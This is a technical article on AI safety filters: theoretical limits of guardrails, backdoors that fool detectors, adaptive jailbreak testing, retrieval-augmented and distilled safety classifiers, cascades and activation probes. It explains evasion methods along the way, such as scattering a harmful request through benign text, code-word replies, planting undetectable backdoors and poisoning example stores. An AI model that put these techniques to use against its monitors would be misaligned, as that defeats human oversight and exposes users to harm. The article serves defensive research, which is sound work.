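Outputs are hard to filter when nobody can quickly tell from reading the text whether it meets the definition of harm. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, and openly racist lyrics are close to that case. A long plan or a large computer program may be harder to filter, since a reader might not foresee what would happen if someone carried out the plan or ran the program.

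A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, to try to destroy any hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that this fails too if a watermark, a hidden pattern in a text's word choices, can survive the filter's edits.

### Does judgement have to be part of the model?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that developers definitely can't align LLMs from outside without understanding how they work inside. The proof supports only the narrower conclusion that a much faster filter with no access to the model's internals can't guarantee safety for every possible LLM.

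A detector with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle, so the main theorem wouldn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a detector wouldn't need the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the detector itself was safe. They direct this argument at Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who proposed guarding powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but pursues no goals.

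But a company might want one system to judge requests and another to carry them out, because a system that can only approve or block has fewer ways to do damage than an agent that can book travel or write software. Using two systems could double the computation, though, and would exceed the time limits of many products.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss a rich source of evidence because they can't read what happens inside the model. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the model has to unlock the request before it can answer, so the request must appear somewhere in its computation. An activation probe might detect it there with less compute than an external filter would need to unlock it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe would recognise the request either.

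Access to a model's internals may not be enough if the person who trained it is malicious. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that such a trainer can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to control a network's output) that is nearly impossible to detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. The trainer could use this to make a detector miss malicious queries.

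Their proof covers networks with a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the later ones, which excludes today's LLMs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its method far from practical. Both results concern finding a backdoor by inspecting the network, so they leave open whether a probe could detect a hidden request while the model is acting on it. They also matter less to a company that trains its own models.

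Making a model more intelligent doesn't reliably improve its judgement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that differences in general ability account for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements in safety to engineering work aimed at safety.

### Policies that no detector can enforce perfectly

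Even a filter with unlimited time can't enforce some policies perfectly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model could produce any string of text, a perfect filter for its output exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. No such algorithm exists for a policy against programs that delete a user's files when run, because no algorithm can determine what every possible program will do.

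Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many errors, but they could be extremely rare in practice. In principle, a filter might be wrong only about outputs longer than all the text in any library. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum on the average error rate. They recommend specifying how many errors a policy tolerates, for what use, and against what kind of attacker. They also note that a system that can stop any action can enforce some rules exactly. For example, it could block every attempt to delete a file without predicting what the program will do.

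*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the stronger claim that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompt through. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of rules can't prove every mathematical truth. But the unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is about the length of the programs that can output a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks every prompt would also be a counterexample, since the proof doesn't require guardrails to let harmless prompts through.

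### Why fixed tests overstate security

Developers often test a defence on a static set of known jailbreaks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes each new attempt based on what was blocked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 published defences this way, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

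A static test measures the average failure rate on a particular set of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can then use it repeatedly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses failures that are rare in testing and common in use. If a proportion ε of the test traffic triggers a failure, the probability that m random test prompts all miss it is:

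(1 − ε)^m

If a failure occurs on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 prompts. Choosing each prompt based on earlier results doesn't help much if the failure has no pattern. In Srivastava's worst case, 1,000 adaptive queries find it at most 10% of the time. An adaptive test that finds no weakness is therefore better evidence of security than a static one, but it isn't proof.

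Repeated attempts help attackers even without a clever strategy. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's prompt injection tests on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one setting, where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25. With safeguards, the chance of success over 200 attempts was 57.1%.

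A static test, which uses only fixed disguises, can also make newer models look more secure than they are. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models, including Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the successful jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks.

### Making attacks more expensive

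Since no defence is guaranteed to stop every attack, a developer can aim to make attacks cost more than attackers can spend. NIST (2026), the US standards agency where Vassilev works, recommends this goal in a news release about the proof. It advises developers to search constantly for new weaknesses, update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is sound advice whether or not the proof is correct.

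Some models have become harder to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for requests about biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours.

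*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak. Its researchers used an automated toolkit to look for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field they tested. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

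These estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and an expert might find a jailbreak for much less. They also apply to whole products, including the models' own refusals, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from filters. An attacker who only wants the information can switch to the cheapest product that will provide it, which limits how much one developer's stronger defences can reduce overall misuse.

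## Can retrieved examples supply the missing context in milliseconds?

A detector that flags a search for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" lacks context about the product. Retrieval-augmented classification keeps such context outside the model, in a store of labelled examples that people can extend at any time. For each query, the system fetches the most similar examples and uses them to classify the query.

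### How a stored example changes a verdict

An encoder first turns the query into an embedding. A search then finds the K stored examples with the closest embeddings and returns their text and labels. In the simplest design, these neighbours vote. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studies a detector of this kind, which gives closer neighbours more weight:

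score = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / dᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if neighbour i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and dᵢ is its distance from the query. Suppose K is 3 and the song search has only harmful neighbours, so its score is 1. Staff then add a harmless search for the same song, at a distance of 0.1. It replaces the farthest neighbour, leaving two harmful ones at distances of 0.2 and 0.4. The score falls to (5 + 2.5) ÷ (10 + 5 + 2.5) = 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the original search now passes without any retraining.

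A vote uses only the neighbours' labels and distances. A request for new lyrics in the song's style that encourage self-harm would also be close to the harmless example, and might pass because of it. Other systems therefore give a trained classifier the neighbours together with the query.

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) was the forerunner of this approach. It trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to classify each prompt using the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. Each example has a label and a short explanation written by a larger LLM. The classifier's first token is its verdict, which avoids the delay of generating an explanation first.

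Chen and colleagues tested it on prompts for image generators. The original store held 7,050 examples from the same dataset as the training data. On a different dataset, I2P++, the system scored only 0.229 on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then added 1,691 examples from held-out parts of I2P++ and another dataset, and the score rose to 0.791 without retraining. When the test included prompts with altered spelling and spacing, adding just 212 examples brought 60% of the improvement that all 1,691 did. They estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

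Part of the jump comes from how the test was built. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are captions from one collection of photographs, and the unsafe ones come from elsewhere, so a neighbour search can classify many prompts correctly by recognising their source. The result shows that new examples can change verdicts without retraining, but it is weaker evidence that they help with subtle cases.

A system can also retrieve rules instead of examples. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) retrieve passages from a written hate speech policy in *Classification is a RAG problem*, so editing the policy changes the verdicts. This is useful when the rules change, but the song search needs an example.

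### Training on misleading examples

Apple's system, ADRAG (Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guard), applies the same idea to much smaller models. Guo and colleagues built it from two ModernBERT encoders, a teacher with 395 million weights and a student with 149 million. They trained the teacher to use retrieved examples, then trained the student to imitate the teacher.

The teacher's training begins with contextual fine-tuning. For each training query x, the system retrieves a set of examples:

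D_x = the K stored examples most similar to x, if their similarity is at least 1 − ε

The cut-off keeps out examples that are the nearest available but still not close. The teacher reads the query followed by each example and its label, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

L_train = average of −log P(correct label | x, D_x)

The loss is close to zero when the teacher gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks.

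A model trained only in this way can copy its neighbours' mistakes. Guo and colleagues give the example of a harmless remark about disliking the colour black, which may retrieve a racist remark in almost the same words. They therefore prepare a second, deliberately worse set of examples for each query, in four ways:

- An LLM without safety training rewrites stored examples so that they become ambiguous or contradict the query's correct label. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward the more confidently the detector gave a wrong answer.
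- Different encoders and similarity measures choose the examples, since products vary in how they search.
- A looser cut-off admits examples that are only vaguely related to the query.
- Typos and rearranged words imitate careless typing, in both the query and the examples.

L_adv is the same loss as before, computed with these worse examples. The teacher's full objective combines the two:

L_total = L_train + λL_adv

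λ sets the weight of the loss on misleading examples. Suppose one version of the teacher gives the song search a 90% probability of being safe when the examples are good and 30% when they are misleading. Its two losses are 0.11 and 1.20. Another version gives 90% and 70%, for losses of 0.11 and 0.36. If λ were zero, both versions would have the same total loss, and training would not favour either. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.71 and 0.28, so training favours the version that misleading examples affect less. A version that ignored its examples would have a higher L_train wherever good examples help.

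### Copying a large detector into a small one

In knowledge distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's output. The student learns more than the fact that the song search is safe. It learns that the teacher gives "safe" a probability of, say, 90%, which also conveys how clear the case is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

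KL = Σ over labels of P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_student)

If the teacher assigns "safe" a probability of 90% and the student assigns it 60%, the divergence is 0.23. It drops to 0.01 when the student reaches 85%, and to zero when the two match.

ADRAG's training runs in three phases, each lasting several passes through the data:

1. Only the teacher trains, using L_total, so the student doesn't start by copying a model that has learned nothing yet.
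2. Both models train together, and the student follows the teacher's outputs as they change from batch to batch.
3. The teacher's weights stay fixed while the student goes on training, which gives the student a stable target and prevents the teacher from overfitting.

An automated search chooses when to switch phases. In a separate search over 400 trials, the best student was trained with a weight of 0.6 on KL divergence and 0.4 on the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

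Distillation worked better than training the small model directly. Across the paper's ten benchmarks, a 149M-parameter model trained the same way as the teacher had an average F1 of 0.792 in the best of 600 trials. The distilled student reached 0.821 in 100 trials, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher's 0.831. The student takes little compute to run, but the training process took a great deal. Guo and colleagues used 70 servers with Nvidia H200 chips.

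A developer can also distil a detector from the teacher's labels alone. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, which took eight hours on one small GPU. They trained students with between 4 million and 500 million weights on those labels and tested them on prompts with labels from other sources.

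| Model | Weights | Harmful prompts flagged (of 5,761) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66M | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5B | 70.8% | 3.8% |

The 66M-parameter student model caught more harmful prompts than its teacher, but it also raised twice as many false alarms, so it may flag prompts more readily in general. It took about 24 ms per request on an ordinary processor.

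Student models can inherit their teacher's labeling errors. Llama Guard 3 had marked some prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as safe, although both sets contain only harmful requests. da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected about 150 of these labels using a second guard and the datasets' own categories, and dropped another 90 prompts. They also added a missing label to 1,711 prompts containing personal information. These corrections barely changed the scores of one of the smallest students. Giving rare categories more weight in training mattered far more, and without it the same student's recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

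These students retrieve nothing, so they can learn about a new song only through retraining.

### Getting the song into the store

ADRAG's store grows in two ways. One is feedback, in which users report wrong verdicts and staff review flagged queries. Guo and colleagues collect several labels for each candidate, from people and from LLMs acting as graders, and accept it under a strict agreement rule:

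add (x, y) to the store if all n labels equal y and n ≥ k

Suppose k is 3. The detector blocks a user's search for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", and the user complains. Two staff members and a grading model all label the search "safe", so it enters the store with its source, the date and a confidence score. When someone else types a similar search, the system retrieves this entry and gives it to the student, which can now return "safe" without any change to its weights. If one of the three had disagreed, the search would not have been stored.

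The entry records the verdict but doesn't explain that the phrase is a song title, so the student has to infer from a labelled search how to treat the new search.

The agreement rule works best on easy cases. If each of three labellers is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, they agree on 73% of queries, and only 0.1% of the accepted labels are wrong. On borderline queries where each labeller is wrong 40% of the time, they agree 28% of the time, and 23% of the accepted labels are wrong. The rule therefore tends to exclude the queries for which a detector most needs examples. Real labellers also make some of the same mistakes, so three people who have never heard of a song could all label a search for it "unsafe".

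The second source is an LLM that reads a written policy, and perhaps a few sample queries, and writes more queries that the policy forbids. The store can then cover harms that no user has yet attempted. But synthetic queries for music about suicide would resemble searches for songs with grim titles, so the song search could retrieve them alongside its own safe example. The teacher's training on contradictory examples matters in such cases.

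### Speed and accuracy

At 300 queries per second on one H100 GPU, the 149M student had a p90 latency of 2.83 ms and a p99 of 3.07 ms. Looking up examples added about 2 ms, with a p99 of 1.85 ms, so a verdict takes about 5 ms. The look-up is fast because the search is approximate, which means it can occasionally miss the closest example. One of the indexes Guo and colleagues used links each stored example to similar ones. The search follows these links towards the query, examining only a small part of a store that may hold tens of millions of entries.

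The paper's claim of a total delay under 6 ms holds for the student but apparently not for the 395M version, whose p99 figures add up to about 6.3 ms. The plain 395M classifier and the 395M version of ADRAG also have identical reported delays, although ADRAG has to read several examples as well as the query, so one measurement was probably used for both. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether the look-up time includes computing the query's embedding. They also analysed the quality of retrieved examples with an encoder of 1.5 billion weights but measured speed with a different one, so the delays may come from a different retriever than the accuracy results.

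Guo and colleagues trained ADRAG on two datasets, WildMix and Dynahate, and treated the other eight benchmarks as out-of-domain. We calculated the averages below from the paper's F1 scores, weighting each dataset equally.

| Detector | Weights | Mean F1, eight datasets | Mean F1 without JailJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.862 | 0.909 |
| ADRAG, teacher size | 395M | 0.861 | 0.892 |
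| ADRAG, distilled | 149M | 0.849 | 0.880 |
| Plain ModernBERT | 395M | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 0.806 | 0.890 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 0.775 | 0.824 |

These averages support two of the headline claims, that the distilled model reaches 98.5% of WildGuard's score and that it beats Llama Guard 3 by 9.5%. The third claim, a 3.3% lead over GPT-4, does not match the table, where the lead works out to 5.4%. It instead matches results in the paper's appendix, in which GPT-4 wrote its own classification instructions and averaged 0.822.

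The distilled model's lead over GPT-4 depends on one dataset, JailJudge, where it scored 0.636 and GPT-4 scored 0.211. Without that dataset, GPT-4 leads by 0.890 to 0.880. GPT-4's score on JailJudge also rose to 0.595 when Guo and colleagues gave it the queries with no instructions and counted a refusal as "unsafe", so its low score may be due more to the instructions than to the model. GPT-4 is also old now, and beating it is no longer much of an achievement.

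The comparison with the plain classifier is a better test of the method, because both use the same encoder. At 395M weights, ADRAG scores 1.9 points higher. The distilled version is less than half the size of the plain classifier and still scores 0.7 points higher. These gains are modest, and they may partly reflect the more than 2,000 trials Guo and colleagues ran to find good training settings. The speed advantage over the large guards is much clearer. Even with the look-up included, the distilled model is nine or ten times as fast as WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which is more than the "up to 5.6×" in the paper's abstract.

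### Where the improvement comes from

To separate the effects of the method's parts, Guo and colleagues trained four versions on one dataset, WildJailbreak, and tested them on six datasets. The averages are weighted by dataset size.

| Version | Weights | Average F1 | Prosocial | ToxicChat | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 395M | 0.557 | 0.570 | 0.638 | 0.528 |
| With retrieval | 395M | 0.563 | 0.601 | 0.622 | 0.471 |
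| With retrieval and misleading examples | 395M | 0.600 | 0.641 | 0.689 | 0.516 |
| Distilled from the version above | 149M | 0.592 | 0.629 | 0.703 | 0.518 |

Retrieval alone raised the average by 0.006. Adding misleading examples to training raised it by another 0.037, which suggests that a detector gains little from retrieved examples unless it has been trained to handle bad ones.

The second and third versions also use different similarity cut-offs. The version with plain retrieval used a strict cut-off of 0.85, and many queries got no examples. On WildJailbreak, only 0.54% got any. The version trained on misleading examples used a cut-off of 0.6, and at least 97% of queries got examples on every dataset except ToxicChat, where 79% did. Some of the improvement may come from having more examples. A version with the looser cut-off and no adversarial training would show whether this is so,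 but the ablation doesn't include one. Guo and colleagues would probably expect it to do badly, since they chose the strict cut-off to keep out noise.

### When the nearest examples point the wrong way

Plain retrieval lowered the detector's F1 on Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, from 0.528 to 0.471. Guo and colleagues found that the query and the retrieved example had opposite labels in 71% of Dynahate pairs. In 35% of the pairs, a safe query was matched with an unsafe example, and in 36% an unsafe query was matched with a safe one. Mismatches made up 20% of the pairs in ToxiGen and 1% in ToxicChat.

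The researchers attribute the mismatches to noisy labels and an uneven mix of classes, but neither explains a figure as high as 71%. If the system had picked Dynahate examples at random, about half would have had the wrong label, and random labelling errors would only move the share closer to half. In this dataset, similar sentences seem more likely to have opposite labels. The most likely reason is that it contains many near-identical sentences in which a word or two changes the meaning, like the remarks about the colour black. An encoder that measures overall similarity places such sentences close together.

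Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this, because the misleading examples are among the closest. A strict cut-off keeps them and discards more distant examples that might have helped. Class-RAG partly addresses the problem by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe examples, so the classifier can compare the query with both kinds. With eight examples instead of four, its average score on I2P++ rose from 0.677 to 0.721, but it had more text to process.

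A store can also fail because its examples differ from the traffic. kNNGuard separates harmful prompts from harmless ones by comparing an LLM's hidden states. Ronchetti tested it with 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, all short, and the AUC was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. The hidden state after the last token shifts as a text gets longer, so long prompts ended up far from every stored example. Without changing any weights, Ronchetti raised the AUC on these prompts to 0.722 by switching to a store of longer examples, and to 0.828 by scoring each prompt at several points along its length.

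The same concern applies to the main evidence for ADRAG. Guo and colleagues write that they built the store from "the training split of each dataset". If that covers all ten benchmarks, ADRAG could retrieve examples from the eight out-of-domain datasets even though the model wasn't trained on them, so the results show how it performs once somebody has collected labelled examples of the new traffic. If it covers only the two training datasets, the test was harder and the result is more impressive.

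The ten benchmarks contain jailbreaks, toxic remarks and harmful requests, most of which a reader can judge without knowing anything about a particular product. None consists of searches in a music application. The song search is the paper's motivating case, but the paper reports no accuracy figures for queries of that kind. Retrieval may well help more with such queries than on public benchmarks, but a developer would have to test this on the product's own traffic.

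### Keeping the store correct

An entry with the wrong label affects every later query that retrieves it. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing all the labels in Class-RAG's store and removing the explanations. The system then switched to "unsafe" on 99.5% of the safe prompts it had judged correctly, but switched to "safe" on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which left the classifier with a strong tendency to flag harmful text. That tendency makes it harder to get harmful requests through by corrupting the store, but a corrupted store could still block nearly every safe request. It also raises doubt about the song search, where a retrieved "safe" example has to override the model's tendency to flag dangerous-sounding words.

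Someone might deliberately plant false entries in the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how malicious content placed in a store persists across queries and sessions. If the store learns from user reports, outsiders can influence it, so the developer has to limit how much any one group of users can contribute. ADRAG's agreement rule helps if the labels come from independent people. ADRAG also records each entry's source and date, so staff can remove everything from a suspect source at once. This would be much harder if the examples had already changed the model's weights.

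Follow-up work in 2026 has focused on honest mistakes in user reports. In *LiSA*, a paper from Google and Seoul National University, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) simulated a guard that gets feedback only on its errors. They reversed some of the reported labels at random and never changed the guard's weights. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks, which mostly concern whether an AI agent may share private information.

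| How the guard uses past reports | F1, all reports correct | F1, 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieves similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Retrieves general rules that an LLM wrote from the reports | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

A general rule applies to far more queries than a single case, so it helps more when the report behind it is right and does more damage when it is wrong. LiSA uses general rules but holds each one back until enough evidence supports it. If a rule has been right s times and wrong c times, its confidence is a low percentile of this distribution:

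Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA measures its confidence in a rule by the 5th percentile of the rule's estimated success rate. A rule that has been right once and never wrong has a confidence of 0.22, while one that has been right 20 times and never wrong has 0.87. With 20% of reports reversed, removing this confidence test lowered LiSA's F1 from 0.917 to 0.854. Judging rules by their plain success rate instead gave 0.883.

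LiSA also looks for groups of similar cases with different labels, and writes narrower rules for them. For example, sharing information with a colleague might be fine for routine work but not when it includes a client's insurance details. When the reports were correct, removing the narrow rules reduced performance more than removing the confidence test (0.031 against 0.003). Dynahate's opposite neighbours are a form of the same problem. However, an LLM has to read LiSA's rules before each verdict, so the method as tested is too slow for a limit of a few milliseconds. Kim and colleagues write the rules offline, and a developer could perhaps use a similar confidence test to decide which examples a small detector may retrieve.

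Stores also need pruning. In *Membrane* (2026), an LLM reviews each verdict together with the entries that the guard retrieved, then creates, updates or deletes an entry, or leaves the store unchanged. It deletes an entry that "actively misled the guard". *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) adds a check before anything enters the store. The system reaches a first verdict by comparing a prompt's hidden states with stored attacks and harmless prompts. One LLM agent then drafts a reply, and another assesses whether the first verdict was right. This takes much longer than a look-up, so a product with a tight time limit would have to run such a check after deciding whether to block the prompt, and use it only to decide what to store.

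Replacing the encoder can invalidate a store even if all its labels are correct, for the same reason that it can break an embedding classifier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports that shifting embeddings by as little as 2% of their length reduced such classifiers to near-random performance. The developer can recompute every stored embedding from its text without relabelling the examples, but would also need to reset the similarity cut-off, because 0.85 from one encoder doesn't mean the same as 0.85 from another.

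## Can costly checks be reserved for suspicious exchanges?

Most exchanges are harmless, and many are obviously so. A product can therefore run a lightweight check on all its traffic and pass only the suspicious exchanges to a more thorough one, an arrangement called a cascade. The second check can use a larger model or longer reasoning, which would be too expensive to run on everything. However, a malicious exchange that the first check misses never reaches the second.

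### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Let c₁ be the cost of the first check per exchange, c₂ the cost of the second, and q the share of traffic that the first check escalates to the second:

average cost = c₁ + q × c₂

In one cascade that Anthropic built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's cost, c₂, is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything.

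The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost (0.33 of 0.43). Halving the share of escalated traffic would save only 0.05, while halving the cost of the first stage would save 0.17. Anthropic therefore looked next for a first stage that costs almost nothing.

With these costs, a cascade is more expensive than the second stage alone if the first stage escalates more than two thirds of traffic. That is unlikely in a general chatbot, but it could happen in a product for biologists if the first stage escalates every question about biology.

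A cascade catches a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it:

recall = share of harmful exchanges escalated × share of those that the second stage flags

Suppose the second stage alone would catch 900 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the first stage escalates 950 of them. The cascade still catches 900 if the second stage would have missed the other 50, but only 850 if it would have caught them all. Recall can't exceed 95% even if the second stage improves, because those 50 exchanges never reach it.

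Developers therefore set the first threshold low. They can do this because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. But a low threshold doesn't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage scores as clearly harmless, which can happen when a query is unlike the training data. The theorem on weak external filters also applies to a weak external first stage, since a request whose harmful content is hidden from that stage never reaches the stronger one.

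The formula also gives the average delay if c₁ and c₂ are times. Suppose a 5 ms detector escalates 5% of queries to an LLM judge that takes 1.5 seconds, about as long as the Gemini judge in the Singapore test. The average delay is 80 ms, but the p90 is 5 ms and the p99 is more than 1.5 seconds. This cascade would meet Uber's limit of 100 ms at p90 but far exceed the same limit at p99.

### Judging the question and the answer together

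Anthropic's cascades developed from the Constitutional Classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. That system used one classifier for requests and another for replies. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a real product. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, and none succeeded.

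An improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was closer to usable. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes two weaknesses of the older design. In one attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, ordinary text and gets the model to reassemble them, so the input classifier never receives the assembled request. In the other, the model replies in code words or metaphors, which the output classifier can't interpret without the request.

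An exchange classifier first judges the request alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context each time. Scattered pieces of a harmful request often become recognisable once the model starts to join them. A code is also easier to spot next to the instructions that set it up. The system stores the classifier's earlier computations so that it only has to process the new tokens in each batch.

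These disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. An attacker who uses one to get past the filter may therefore receive a worse answer. But the gap suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy less than others, and attackers can look for those.

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to find universal jailbreaks for each design that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

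Some of that improvement may come from the size of the classifier. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older design used a smaller model to check replies. The larger model also made the new system 50% more expensive. The exchange classifier needed no special training, though, because Sharma and colleagues gave their existing input classifier the reply as well.

To reduce the cost, they built the cascade described above, in which both stages are exchange classifiers. They set the first threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that came from the cascade. Since a cascade with these proportions costs 43% as much as its second stage alone, it accounts for a factor of about 2.3. Newer models and more efficient software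 must account for the rest, which is also about 2.3. (The paper puts the saving from the updated second stage at a factor of three, which doesn't quite fit its other figures.)

Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts against the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of the five produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

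### Reading the model's own numbers

An LLM processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, reflect the token's meaning in its context. An activation probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, each activation h has a learned weight w, and b is a learned constant:

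z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe turns z into a score between 0 and 1 in the same way as Reflex-Guard's simplest classifier. But Reflex-Guard needs a separate network to compute its embedding, and a probe uses numbers that the guarded model already computes.

Probes need far less computation than a separate classifier. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

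Probes also add little delay. Llorente-Saguer measured about 4 ms on top of the model's normal processing, compared with 50 to 90 ms for separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The exact ratio means little because the hardware differed and the probes read models with only about a billion weights. When the probe had to run the host model itself, it took 26 ms.

However, the probe was less accurate than the best guard models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 80% of harmful prompts on average, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard caught almost all. A probe also can't block a request before the model starts processing it, because it has nothing to read until then.

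### Training a probe on unfinished replies

A probe that checks a reply as the model writes it produces a score at every token. If one high score is enough to stop the reply, a single odd token can end a harmless conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore average z over the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a z of −4 and one has a z of 8. The high token alone would score above 0.999, but the average z across all 16 is −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. If the text is harmful, many neighbouring tokens should have high values, so the average will also be high.

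In use, the probe replaces this window with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

new average = α × zₜ + (1 − α) × old average

A larger α gives more weight to the latest token.

The training labels cause a different difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to ask how to make a restricted chemical. The opening then appears in one exchange labelled "harmful" and one labelled "harmless", so ordinary training pushes the probe to score it 0.5 even though it is harmless. The output classifier from 2025 learned from labels of this kind.

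Sharma and colleagues solve this by giving the positions in an exchange different weights in the loss. Positions that the probe considers harmful count the most:

weightₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / sum of e^(z̄) over all positions

loss = sum over all positions of weightₜ × ordinary loss at t

This is a softmax, a standard way to turn a list of numbers into weights that add up to 1. (The full formula has a setting that controls how even the weights are, which they left at 1.) The table below compares softmax weights with equal weights for an exchange with three positions and smoothed values of −4, −4 and 4.

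| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.35 | 4.02 |

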